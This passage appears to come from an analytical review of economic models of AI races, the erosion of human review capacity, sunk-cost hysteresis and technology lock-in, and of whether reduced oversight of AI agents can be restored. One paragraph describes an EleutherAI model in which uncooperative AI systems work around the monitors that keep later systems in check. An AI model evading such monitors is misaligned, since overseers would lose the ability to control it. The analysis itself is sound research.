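The model's unit of time has no fixed length. If the firms have a monthly discount factor of 0.9, as in some of the earlier examples, a unit is about 28 months. The longest lag is then 17 months at a hazard of 0.9 and two and a half months at 0.6. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions that letting an outside evaluator follow a company's internal progress could shorten the lag. A shorter lag makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, because racing together remains a Nash equilibrium with a lag of any length.

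### A bad equilibrium and a ratchet

At a hazard of 0.9, two racing firms are in a bad equilibrium. Both would prefer that they both slow down, but neither gains by slowing alone. As with the grim trigger in the monthly game, only their expectations keep them there. Either firm can slow down or return to full speed at any time, so if each became convinced that the other was about to slow, both could slow the same day. When a ratchet holds oversight down, a change in expectations isn't enough, because the company still has to rebuild what it lost.

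A bad equilibrium can nonetheless pass for a ratchet in the data. Suppose two firms are pacing at a hazard of 0.9 when some reassuring test results convince them that the hazard is 0.4. They start to race. Soon afterwards the results turn out to be wrong, and the firms again believe in 0.9. Pacing is possible once more, but so is racing, and if each firm expects the other to continue, both will. The cause of the fall is gone and restraint has not come back. (The theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium firms will choose, so this story assumes that they stick with what they were doing.)

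Two tests can tell the cases apart. The first is a temporary shock in the opposite direction, which can end a bad equilibrium. If a scare pushed the perceived hazard above 1 for a while, permanent racing would no longer be an equilibrium, and the pacing that replaced it could outlast the scare. A firm without reviewers, however, would still have to rebuild its team. The second test is whether oversight recovers when rivals get a believable way to move together, such as a common start date and a means of checking that everyone keeps to it. If oversight then returns quickly and cheaply, expectations were keeping it low. If it stays low although everyone wants it back, something else is the cause.

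Choi and colleagues describe another bad equilibrium of this type. Two firms decide whether to deploy an AI product now or test it for another period, and the first to deploy gets a larger market share. For some parameter values, both firms deploy too early only because each expects the other to, although both waiting would also be an equilibrium. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by "FOMO", the fear of missing out. A firm can withdraw its product in the second period if the product proves unsafe.

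In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can pause but can't lose capability, which comes close to a ratchet. After a spell of racing they are above the threshold, and if they stop, they have to live with the hazard until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.9, this wait is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 0.12 units of time, or three and a half months at the monthly discount factor of 0.9. Since *g* is 1/2, each month of racing requires a month of waiting. If two firms have raced from the threshold for longer than three and a half months, an agreement to stop and wait would leave both worse off than racing on. Whatever they expect of each other, they keep racing because of the capability they have already built, not because they have lost people who could check it.

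Irreversibility can also encourage restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can't resume development once they stop. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain ceiling, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will stop too. Because stopping is permanent, a firm can't use a pause to lull its rival and then start again. Competition still raises the ceiling. In one example, the ceiling is a technology level of about 1.0 when the firms always split the market evenly, and about 3.5 when market share depends moderately on who is ahead.

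This result requires trust as well as visibility. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. If that suspicion is strong enough and news of a stop arrives with some delay, every equilibrium of the version they study ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing for ever are both equilibria. Faster detection can even make things worse for a while, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

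### From speed to oversight

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* choose their speed, and the model does not include oversight. Its results apply to oversight only if a company's speed depends on how much it checks. Suppose that full checking halves a company's speed and that each cut in checking restores a proportional part of the lost speed. Choosing a speed between 1/2 and 1 then also means choosing a level of oversight between 1 (full checking) and 0 (none). If unchecked work also creates the kind of danger in the model, which builds up and would harm rivals too, three results carry over. High and low oversight can both be stable under the same conditions. A company that restores its checks alone may end up worse off, even though all companies would gain if they restored theirs together. Cuts in checking are also harder to deter the longer they stay hidden.

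The particular numbers don't carry over. The link between speed and checking also varies from company to company. A company whose pace is limited by a shortage of computing power gains little by dismissing reviewers, so it has little reason to copy a rival that does. In the model of Han and colleagues, unsafe rounds are closer to skipped checks, because a team explicitly saves the cost of precautions and moves faster as a result. But Han's teams have no staff to lose either, and they can play safe again in the next round.

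The most demanding assumption is that firms can change course freely. A company that has let its reviewers go cannot, and even a modest cost of returning to pacing could keep it racing. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.055 more than racing to a firm that earns 1 per unit of time. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, that is about a month and a half of current profits. As in the monthly game, a higher cost would prevent a return to pacing even if each firm trusted the other.

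The safety threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. In Gan's model, by contrast, AI labs produce safety knowledge through their own research. In his calibration, a year of this research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level by almost two thirds, so delay gives labs time to make later systems safer. But when a single lab slows to the pace that would be best for all, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would under a common rule.

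Human review may contribute to safety knowledge in a similar way, since people who read an agent's work learn how it fails. If so, cutting oversight would also lower *g*, which would raise both cutoffs. In the worked case with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing stops being an equilibrium once *g* falls below 0.1. Firms that had cut their checks that far would need to revive safety work before an agreement to slow down could hold.

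## Models of lost review capacity

Firms in the race models could raise their oversight again whenever they chose, but a real company can do so only if it still has people who can find the faults. Several recent models treat this ability as a stock that grows with practice and shrinks with disuse, as studies of doctors and pilots suggest. Whether a temporary cut in review does lasting damage depends on how the stock recovers, and the models make very different assumptions about that.

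### A capacity that can collapse

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems, test alternatives and change course. This is broader than review capacity, but reviewing an agent's work draws on much the same skills. The capacity *z* lies between 0 and 1. So does exploration *s*, the amount of diagnosis, testing and revision that people do for themselves. AI assistance at intensity *a* displaces some of it:

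*s* = *s*₀ − α*a*

Here *s*₀ is exploration without AI, and α is the amount that a full unit of AI displaces. Capacity then changes at the rate

d*z*/d*t* = η*sz*^γ(1 − *z*) − ρ(1 − *s*)*z*

The part before the minus sign is growth and the part after it is decay.

- **η*s*:** practice builds capacity, and η measures how well it does so.
- ***z*^γ:** existing capacity helps to build more, because people learn faster among mentors and established routines. At γ = 2, halving *z* cuts this factor to a quarter.
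- **(1 − *z*):** growth slows as capacity approaches its maximum.
- **ρ(1 − *s*)*z*:** skills fade, and they fade faster the less people practise.

Battu's benchmark sets η = 4, ρ = 1, γ = 2, *s*₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.60. Capacity holds steady when growth equals decay, which with these values means

*z*(1 − *z*) = (1 − *s*)/(4*s*)

The left side is at most 1/4, so no positive capacity can last once *s* is below 0.5. Exploration falls to 0.5 at an AI intensity of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.6, or about 0.583. Above that intensity, capacity declines toward zero from any starting point. At lower intensities, the equation has two solutions. The higher is the capacity the company can sustain, and the lower is a tipping point. A company above the tipping point recovers to the higher level, while one below it keeps losing capacity.

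| AI intensity | Exploration | Sustainable capacity | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | None | None |

Suppose a company that doesn't use AI adopts it at full intensity to keep up with its rivals, and the pressure later ends. If the company then gives up AI altogether, it recovers as long as it has kept at least about 0.05 of its full review capacity. If it only reduces its intensity to 0.5, it must have kept about 0.29. The second case is more realistic, since few companies would abandon AI completely.

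It also leaves less time to cut back on AI use. At full intensity, capacity falls from 0.95 to 0.29 in about 2.2 units of time and to 0.05 in about 5.1. One unit is the time in which people who never practised would lose 63% of their capacity. If one unit were a year, the company would have a little over two years to return to moderate AI use and about five years to return to using no AI.

A company below the tipping point can still recover, but removing the AI isn't enough. It has to rebuild capacity directly by training people, or temporarily make their practice more effective. For example, with no AI, doubling η through better mentoring would lower the tipping point to about 0.02. A company with a capacity of 0.04 would then see its capacity grow, and could end the extra mentoring once capacity had passed 0.05.

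In Battu's model, a team with little capacity can still do familiar work efficiently, so managers might not notice the loss until the work changes. The chance that the team escapes an outdated routine falls exponentially with 1/*z*. An AI assistant that asks people for their own diagnosis before offering one could increase exploration, which would make α negative and reverse the result.

Battu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from data. The model has no competing firms, so the pressure in the example comes from outside the model.

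### Slow recovery or a ratchet

The tipping point exists because γ is above 1. With γ = 1 and everything else unchanged, full AI intensity reduces capacity from 0.96 to 0.25 and holds it there. When the AI is removed, capacity returns to 0.96 from any level above zero, so the company would have a long period of weak review but no permanent loss. A team with only 0.05 left would be back at 0.9 in less than two units of time.

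So the important question about a real review team is whether learning becomes disproportionately harder when little skill is left. That is plausible if the last experienced reviewers have gone and nobody can teach the new ones, but less so if the company can hire experienced people from elsewhere. Battu assumes increasing returns and doesn't test for them, but does propose a suitable experiment, close to a ratchet test for skill, in which different groups reach the same level of AI assistance by different routes and then attempt unfamiliar tasks. If their past use of AI doesn't affect their performance, a model doesn't need a stock of skill. If it does, and retraining closes the gap, that would support Battu's account.

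Increasing returns are not the only possible source of two stable states. In Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, capability *H* follows

d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

where *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate, and α and β are the rates of learning and forgetting. Learning is roughly proportional to existing capability, as with γ = 1. But people also delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and when others delegate. Full capability with no delegation is therefore stable, and so is full delegation with no capability.

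Park and colleagues describe the second state as practically irreversible, with a recovery time of about 100/α. They extrapolate that figure from the speed of learning at zero capability, but people learn faster as they improve. If people stopped delegating altogether, they would go from zero to half of full capability in about 4.6/α under the same equation. They stay in the second state mostly because they keep choosing to delegate, so a company that ordered its staff to do the work themselves could escape it, though slowly.

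### Better checkers and weaker reserves

A company may also let its reviewers' skills decline because that is the cheapest course. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, study an organisation whose automated checker occasionally fails, leaving people to find errors without it. They add up three sources of evidence about whether a piece of work contains an error: 0.25 from what untrained people can see, *K* from trained skill and *G* from the checker. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of good work, they detect a share

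Φ(√(0.25 + *K* + *G*) − 1.645)

of the errors, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The more evidence people already have, the less an extra unit of skill adds. For a team with *K* = 2.46, one more unit raises detection by 11 percentage points if the team works alone, by 7 points beside a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), and by only about 0.1 points beside a strong one (*G* = 16). The extra unit would still add 11 points whenever the checker failed. But in Gan and Gan's illustration the checker fails only a fifth of the time, so a company with a strong checker has less reason to train its team.

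Three simulated organisations differ only in their checkers. Each has adapted to a long period in which its checker worked, and then the checker fails.

| Checker | Skill kept | Detection with checker | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
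| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These organisations foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from the errors they miss, so neither carelessness nor competition explains their weak reserve of skill. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During failures, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other. Letting skill decline is reasonable if only the average error rate matters, but a poor choice if a single error during a failure could be catastrophic.

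Competition can matter when others bear part of the harm. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the damage keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and its detection rate when the checker first fails is 23% instead of 50%. A company racing to release products whose faults would mostly hurt outsiders is in a similar position.

The decline in this model is reversible. Ten periods after the failure, the organisation with the best checker is only about 6 points behind the one with the worst. It recovers because a given amount of training adds the same skill however little the team has left, whereas Battu assumes the opposite. The harm comes from the errors that get through during the first few periods.

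To prevent those errors, the organisation needs enough skill before the failure. Suppose it needs a skill level of 1 at all times, loses 10% of its skill per period, and new training takes four periods to have an effect. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods, all too low. It must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. In general, if a fraction *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods, the organisation must start with *q*^(−(*L*−1)) times the required skill. Training already under way and qualified outside help reduce this amount. The organisation can also accept more false alarms for a while. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the best-checker organisation's initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6%.

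The argument holds only if skill and the checker can replace each other. Gan and Gan note that some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, and a company with such a tool might train its reviewers more.

### Workers who leave and AI that oversees AI

Trained reviewers can take their skill to a competitor. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models workers who are less productive than an AI system but must take over when it fails. Keeping them involved reduces a firm's output, but they lose skill without practice. The involvement needed to preserve their skill is γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the rate of skill loss, φ is the rate of learning and π is the chance that the AI fails. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, the required involvement rises from 57% to 92% as π falls from 0.45 to 0.05, because a more reliable AI gives people fewer chances to practise. If workers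 can't leave, the firm trains the least skilled most, since that is the cheapest way to get an adequate fallback. With two rival employers, training also attracts workers who want to improve, which can shift it toward the most skilled. If workers respond only weakly to offers of training, mobility reduces training below the level a single firm would choose. One of two identical firms may train workers whom the other then hires. Because the least skilled learn fastest in this model, it has no tipping point like Battu's.

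AI can also supply part of the oversight. In a model from the research group EleutherAI, people and cooperative AI systems build the monitors and fixes that keep later systems in check, while uncooperative AI systems find ways around them. The human workforce stays fixed, so when AI labour is ten times as large, people contribute only about 9% of the total. Oversight then depends mainly on AI that is still cooperative. In EleutherAI's central case, the uncooperative share of AI labour starts at 5% and settles near 25%. If cooperative systems accidentally produced uncooperative ones at half the assumed rate, the share would stay just under 10%. EleutherAI acknowledges that several influential parameters rest on weak evidence and that the model omits any policy response to warning signs. The model still illustrates a second kind of capacity loss, in which a company that had replaced its reviewers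 with AI could no longer trust that AI.

### Rivals with eroding capacity

Two models with promising titles don't fully combine competition with lost skill. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models one firm with junior and senior staff. AI takes over more and more tasks, and juniors can become seniors only by practising on the tasks it doesn't cover, so the firm gradually stops producing experts. In the baseline, the firm has too few seniors from 2032. By 2035, lost output is only 1.5%, but the firm's capacity for work the AI doesn't cover has fallen much further. The AI vendor learns from all its customers, so a firm's own restraint can't stop the change. This market pressure doesn't come from rivals responding to each other's choices.

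Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, do model rivals, but the loss is consumer demand. Each of *N* firms keeps the whole cost saving when it automates a job (the wage minus the cost of the AI), while the lost spending of the dismissed worker reduces sales at every firm. The share of jobs automated exceeds the level that would be best for all the firms by

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

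where ℓ is the demand lost per job and *k* measures how quickly further jobs become harder to automate. Going from two firms to five raises this excess from 0.5ℓ/*k* to 0.8ℓ/*k*. A similar problem could arise with reviewers if firms hire from a common pool, because a firm that stops training them saves the whole cost but suffers only part of the shortage. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also argue that no voluntary agreement can enforce itself, but their firms choose only once, and repeated play could change that result.

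The model by Singh and colleagues comes the closest of these models to combining repeated AI races with the question of whether declines in human oversight can be reversed. However, it lasts only two periods, which is too short for a long-running threat to restrain rivals.

The two-firm example can show what happens when the two are joined. Let the first firm's monthly earnings be

0.4(*h*₁ + *h*₂) − *ch*₁²/2

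where *c* is the cost of checking, so far equal to 1. Suppose that a price war keeps oversight low for so long that both firms lose their experienced reviewers. The remaining staff work more slowly and *c* rises to 1.6, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then the price war ends. A firm acting alone now checks 0.4/*c* of the work, so its oversight is 0.25 where it used to be 0.4. The joint best is 0.8/*c*, which has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5.

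Restored trust can't make up the difference, because if the firms went back to 0.8 without rebuilding their teams, each would earn 0.128 a month, less than the 0.15 it earns with no agreement.

The highest level that a grim trigger can sustain also shrinks in proportion, to (0.4 + 0.8δ^*L*)/*c*. At δ = 0.9 and a twelve-month detection lag, it drops from 0.63 to 0.39, slightly below what each firm used to choose without any agreement. The patience needed for full cooperation doesn't change, so with prompt detection the firms can still sustain the new joint best whenever δ is at least 0.5.

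The prospect of losing reviewers can make cooperation easier before any have left. If a breakdown immediately raised *c* to 1.6 at both firms, each would earn 0.15 a month afterwards instead of 0.24. This harsher outcome would deter cheating from 0.8 at any δ above 0.32, whereas the threshold in the original example was 0.5. But a false alarm that set off the punishment would do lasting damage.

Now suppose each firm can pay to rebuild its team and bring *c* back to 1 from the next month. At δ = 0.9, a firm that rebuilds alone, without an agreement, earns 0.18 a month instead of 0.15. The extra 0.03 a month is worth 0.27 today, and its rival gains twice as much without paying anything. If both firms agree to rebuild and hold oversight at 0.8, each earns 0.32 a month. A firm that secretly failed to rebuild would avoid the expense and earn 0.37 in the first month, but only 0.21 a month once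 its rival had responded. The agreement can therefore hold only if rebuilding costs each firm less than about 0.85. If the cost is between 0.27 and 0.85, neither firm rebuilds alone, but both may do so under an agreement. If it is higher, each would rather let the other pay, and oversight stays at 0.5 at best.

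## Models of sunk investment and lock-in

In the last example, two firms knew what rebuilding their review teams would cost and how much they would benefit. A real company knows neither very well, because agents improve, wages change, and nobody can say in advance how much an undetected error will cost. When a decision is expensive to reverse and its benefit is uncertain, a company often does better to wait. Waiting can keep oversight low after the pressure of a race has gone, even if reviewers are easy to find and the rivals trust each other. It can also keep oversight high for years after a cut would have been profitable.

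### The band between cutting and restoring

Economists call the ability to delay or reverse such a decision a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its owner the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) set out the standard model of how such options cause hysteresis. In the model, a firm pays one cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. Both costs are sunk, meaning the firm can't recover them. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) includes hiring new workers and severance pay among these costs, so the model is easy to adapt to a review team.

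Suppose a company's reviewers catch errors that would otherwise cost it 100 a year. Doing without them saves *x* a year in wages and delay, and *x* varies over time. Dismissing the team has a one-time cost of 200, for severance and new monitoring software, and hiring and training a new one costs 400. At an interest rate of 5%, these sums are equivalent to 10 and 20 a year. If the company expected *x* to stay constant from now on, it would dismiss its reviewers if *x* was above 110 and restore them if *x* was below 80. Between 80 and 110, it would make no change.

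Uncertainty makes this band much wider. At *x* = 111, dismissing the team brings a net gain of only 1 a year. If *x* then drops to 60, the company has wasted 200 and must either pay another 400 or put up with a bad arrangement. Waiting costs it almost nothing, and it can still dismiss the team next year if *x* keeps rising.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, show how to calculate the right moment to act. Let *V* be the present value of the benefit and *C* the cost. The company acts as soon as *V* reaches some trigger *V*\*. A higher trigger means a larger net gain, *V*\* − *C*, but the company has to wait longer for it. If *V* starts at *V*₀, grows by α a year on average and has a volatility of σ, a payment of 1 on the day it reaches the trigger is worth

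(*V*₀/*V*\*)^β

today. Here β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − *r* = 0

and *r* is the discount rate. The company wants to make (*V*₀/*V*\*)^β × (*V*\* − *C*) as large as possible, which gives

*V*\* = *C* × β/(β − 1).

Dixit and colleagues point out that a monopolist sets its price by the same formula, with the elasticity of demand in place of β. The investor waits longer to get a higher margin, much as the monopolist gives up sales to get one.

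With no average growth, a volatility of 20% and a discount rate of 5%, β is 2.16 and the trigger is 1.86 times the cost. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already found that it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. For the decision to go back, β is the negative solution of the same equation, −1.16, and the trigger is 0.54 times break-even.

In the example, a company with reviewers therefore dismisses them when *x* reaches 1.86 × 110, or about 205. A company without reviewers restores them when *x* falls to 0.54 × 80, or about 43. These are one-way triggers, calculated as if each decision were final. If the company can change its mind again at the same costs, a mistake does less harm, and the band between the triggers is a little narrower.

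| | Dismiss reviewers when the saving rises to | Restore them when it falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Saving never changes | 110 | 80 |
| Saving uncertain, each decision final | 205 | 43 |
| Saving uncertain, decisions reversible at the same costs | 183 | 51 |
| As above, with both one-off costs reduced to 10 | 121 | 84 |

The last row illustrates a central result of *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, that even small sunk costs produce a good deal of hysteresis. The interest on a cost of 10 is only 0.5 a year, but the company still waits for a change of about 20% in either direction before it acts.

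### Sunk costs hold oversight up as well as down

Two hypothetical companies both have reviewers and start with a saving of *x* = 100. A price war temporarily raises the saving to 190 at the first company and 170 at the second. The first passes its trigger of 183 and dismisses its reviewers, while the second keeps them. After the price war, both return to *x* = 100 with the same costs and prospects, but only the second still has human review. The first will not restore review until *x* drops to 51. This meets the ratchet test.

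The second company shows the opposite effect. At *x* = 170, it would have saved 70 a year by dismissing its reviewers, more than enough to cover the one-off cost if the price war had lasted, but it kept them. If dismissing them had been free and easy to reverse, it would have done so as soon as *x* passed 100. Sunk costs thus protect oversight from small and brief shocks at a company that has never cut review, and keep it low only after a large shock.

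Firms seem to behave this way. According to *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992), they don't invest until the price is well above long-run average cost, and they stay in business for long periods while making operating losses. But *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models research projects with unpredictable outcomes and finds that a firm may abandon one quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while still expecting a profit. A company that treats unreviewed work as an experiment might likewise end it sooner than the ordinary formula implies.

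A few features of AI push the band in one direction. Restoring a team may well cost more than dismissing one, especially if skills have decayed. If the company expects the saving *x* to rise by 2% a year because agents keep getting faster, the one-way triggers fall from 205 and 43 to about 180 and 29. The company then dismisses its reviewers sooner and is slower to bring them back, since it expects any fall in the saving to be temporary. More uncertainty widens the band on both sides. At a volatility of 40%, the one-way triggers are 3.3 and 0.30 times break-even, so a company that is very uncertain about where AI is going should be very reluctant to dismiss or restore its reviewers.

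Companies can also cut review gradually. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (Cha, Han and colleagues, 2026) models a financial firm that chooses how much of its operations to automate as it passes through calm and stressful periods. Each change in the level of automation has a cost proportional to its size. The firm therefore keeps the level fixed while it is within a range where one more unit of change, up or down, would bring in less than it costs. When the level is outside this range, the firm adjusts it only as far as the nearest edge.

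For example, suppose a company would ideally let agents do 40% of its work unreviewed in calm times and 75% during a race. With shares written as fractions, a gap from the ideal costs the company 5 times the square of the gap, and changing the share costs 2 per unit. Assume for simplicity that the company ignores the future. It then tolerates any gap of up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points. When the race starts, it raises the unreviewed share from 40% to only 55%. When the race ends, the share is 15 points above the old ideal, so the company leaves it at 55%. Human oversight has fallen from 60% to 45% of the work and stays there, even though it never reached the 25% that was ideal during the race.

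Cha and colleagues prove that automation adopted under stress can outlast the stress by at least one period if the gain from undoing it is smaller than the cost of switching. How much longer it lasts depends on the model's parameter values. Their data come from the US stock market. In their model, automation reduces the risk of large losses, whereas removing human review may increase it, but the result about switching costs doesn't depend on that difference.

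### Fear of being second

The calculations so far assume that the opportunity to cut review will still be worth as much next year, but in a race it may be worth less. If a rival automates first and takes the customers, a company that waited has lost the benefit it was waiting for.

*Strategic investment under uncertainty* distinguishes two simple ways to include a rival. If the company can foresee the rival's arrival, waiting has a higher running cost. If the rival could arrive at any time, the company faces a constant risk of a sudden loss. Both make the company act earlier. In the second case, the formula changes only in its discount rate, which rises by the yearly rate at which a rival might appear and take the whole benefit. The trigger falls from 1.86 times the cost with no rival to 1.44 times at a rate of 0.1 a year and 1.21 times at a rate of 0.5, which corresponds to a 39% chance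 of losing the opportunity within a year.

This treats the rival's move as a random event, although the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose instead that two companies can each automate at the same cost, that the first to do so gets the full benefit while it is alone, and that each gets half once both have automated. The second company then waits until the full benefit reaches 3.73 times the cost, so that its half is worth 1.86 times the cost. Neither company can safely wait to go first until the full benefit reaches 1.86 times the cost. If one planned to move at that level, the other would move just before it, and the first would respond by moving earlier still. This continues until going first is worth no more than coming second, which happens when the full benefit is about 1.27 times the cost. At that point the opportunity is worth about 8% of the cost to each company, compared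 with about 19% for a company that was certain of going first and could choose when to move.

In the review example, the trigger for dismissing the team falls from 205 to about 139. With many competitors, the value of waiting can almost disappear, so companies invest almost as soon as they expect to break even.

Competition does not speed up the return to human review in the same way. A company that restores review rarely has to fear that a rival will do so first and take the benefit. Such a race could start if customers began to pay for reviewed work and stayed with the first supplier to offer it, but companies usually race to work faster, and review slows them down. Competition therefore lowers the upper trigger but leaves the lower one about where it was. This is a better reason to expect a ratchet than sunk costs alone, because competition removes most of the protection that sunk costs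 gave to oversight but none of the delay they cause in restoring it. This asymmetry is an inference from models of investment in general, none of which includes human review.

### Pilots and flexible systems

In Tewari's (2026) *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company can deploy an AI system now, wait, or run a pilot, which earns nothing at first but teaches the company things it can use later. In each period, the surplus from a deployed system depends on the company's capability multiplied by the quality of the AI. A company that deploys today captures only part of any later improvement in AI, because it has built its systems around current models and suppliers. Tewari calls the share it captures "modularity".

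In his numerical example, AI has a quality of 1 today. If the company expects a quality of 1.8 in the next period and its modularity is 0.2, deploying now is worth −0.10, waiting is worth 0.01, and a pilot is worth 0.12. If it expects 2.4 instead, deploying now is worth 0.02 and a pilot is worth 0.73. Faster expected progress therefore makes AI more valuable, but it makes committing to AI today less attractive relative to a pilot. Greater modularity can reverse this ranking. If expected quality is 1.8 and modularity is 0.8, deploying now is the best choice, worth 0.36.

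There is some evidence that companies do wait. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workforce was more exposed to generative AI reduced their investment after a widely used AI assistant launched in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty and the value of waiting.

A trial of unreviewed work is a pilot as long as the company keeps its reviewers and has decided what would make it stop, as Vercel did. If the company dismisses its reviewers on the first day, the trial is already a full deployment. Tewari recommends that companies decide in advance which result would lead to full deployment and which would end the pilot.

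The model represents pre-emption only as a fixed penalty for delay. With an expected quality of 1.8 and a modularity of 0.2, a company that would lose more than about 0.22 by either waiting or running a pilot should deploy at once, even though it expects to lose money on the deployment. Tewari chose the numbers to illustrate the argument, and he leaves rivals' behaviour to later research. He works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI.

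In a continuous-time version of the model, full modularity lowers the AI quality threshold at which a company commits by about 59%, because a flexible system costs less to install and gains more from later progress. Flexible tools could therefore make companies give up review sooner. They might also make it cheaper to restore an approval step later, which would raise the lower trigger. Companies in Tewari's model can't withdraw once they have deployed, so it can't show which effect is larger.

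### Costs that fall as others adopt

In all these models, a company's reason to cut review depends on its own costs and on the state of the technology. Adoption by other companies can change those costs. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, ask when it is cheaper for an organisation to give a task to an AI system than to a person, after adding the expected cost of failures to both. They split the cost of the AI into a fixed training cost *T*, shared among *n* deployments, and a running cost *M*:

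*T*/*n* + *M*

Suppose that training a system to check code costs 1 million, that each deployment then costs 2 to run, and that a person does the same work for 12. With 50,000 deployments, the AI costs 22 per deployment and the person is cheaper. Above 100,000 deployments, the AI is cheaper, even though it has not improved. Each organisation that adopts it lowers the cost for the next, and Banerjee and Singh suggest that this could set off a cascade of adoption across an industry. However, their model concerns a single organisation's decision, and they assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with capability than the cost of people rises with skill.

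The economist W. Brian Arthur analysed this kind of process in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He uses "increasing returns" to mean that a system becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. In his model, two systems, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order and choose once. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B.

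Suppose each adopter chooses between two systems, A and B, and values the one they prefer at 5 units more than the other. Every past adoption of a system adds 1 unit to its value for everyone. At first, everyone chooses the system they prefer. But once A is ahead by more than 5 adoptions, a person who prefers B gains more from A's larger following than they lose by giving up B. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead can only grow. The same happens with B if it gets ahead by more than 5 adoptions.

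Until one system locks in, the lead goes up or down by 1 at random with each adopter. If indifferent adopters follow their taste, a system locks in when its lead reaches 6, which takes 36 adoptions on average. The two systems start with equal chances of winning, but one that is 3 ahead has a 75% chance, even though its own quality has not changed.

The worse system can win. Suppose each adoption of A adds 1 unit to its value for the next adopter, while each adoption of B adds 2. If the first six adopters all happen to prefer A, which has a probability of 1 in 64, A still locks in. After 100 people have adopted A, their adoptions add 100 units to its value for the next person, while 100 adoptions of B would have added 200.

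A temporary shock can have the same permanent effect. Suppose system A lets agents act without human approval, system B requires approval, and the benefits from adoption are equal for both. B is three adopters ahead when a price war breaks out, and the next ten companies all choose A because they urgently need speed. A is now seven ahead, so even after the price war ends, companies that would prefer to keep approval choose A. This affects only later companies, since no company in Arthur's model chooses twice. A company that wanted to change systems would also have to pay the sunk costs of doing so.

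### Agent tools without approval points

Whether agents fit this pattern in practice depends on several claims, some better supported than others. It is well established that software costs little to copy, so the fixed cost per user falls as use spreads. He and colleagues documented how human review can fall behind as AI tools spread. It is also reasonable to expect increasing returns from the protocols agents use to call other software, because a protocol becomes more useful as more services support it.

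The rest is conjecture. Suppliers might design their services for customers who respond within seconds, so a company that waits for human approval would have more timeouts and failed orders. Customers might come to expect delivery times that a process with human review can't meet. Staff who have only worked with unreviewed agents might build workflows with no natural place to stop for approval. As in Arthur's model, each of these would make review more expensive for a company because of what other companies had done. But nobody appears to have measured how much any of them would add to the cost of restoring an approval step.

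The argument also has a gap, because agents may have increasing returns even if *unreviewed* agents do not. If a company can turn an approval step on or off, companies with and without review can use the same tool and protocol. Both then benefit from every new adopter, so the tool's lead does not lock out review. Vercel's engineers, for example, can still choose to review a low-risk change.

Increasing returns could even help oversight. If a popular protocol had a standard way to pause an agent and ask a person, every new service that supported it would make human approval easier for everyone. A protocol without one would make oversight harder, because a company couldn't add the pause unless the service at the other end understood it. The design of shared tools while several are still competing may therefore matter more than the choices of any one company that uses them.

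### How common harmful lock-in is

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior system. Paul David had made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in 1985, when he argued that an early lead among typists and typewriter makers had locked it in, even though August Dvorak's later layout was better. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). The most favourable results for Dvorak's layout came from a poorly controlled US Navy experiment in which Dvorak himself seems to have been involved, and a 1956 government study found that retraining typists was not worth the cost.

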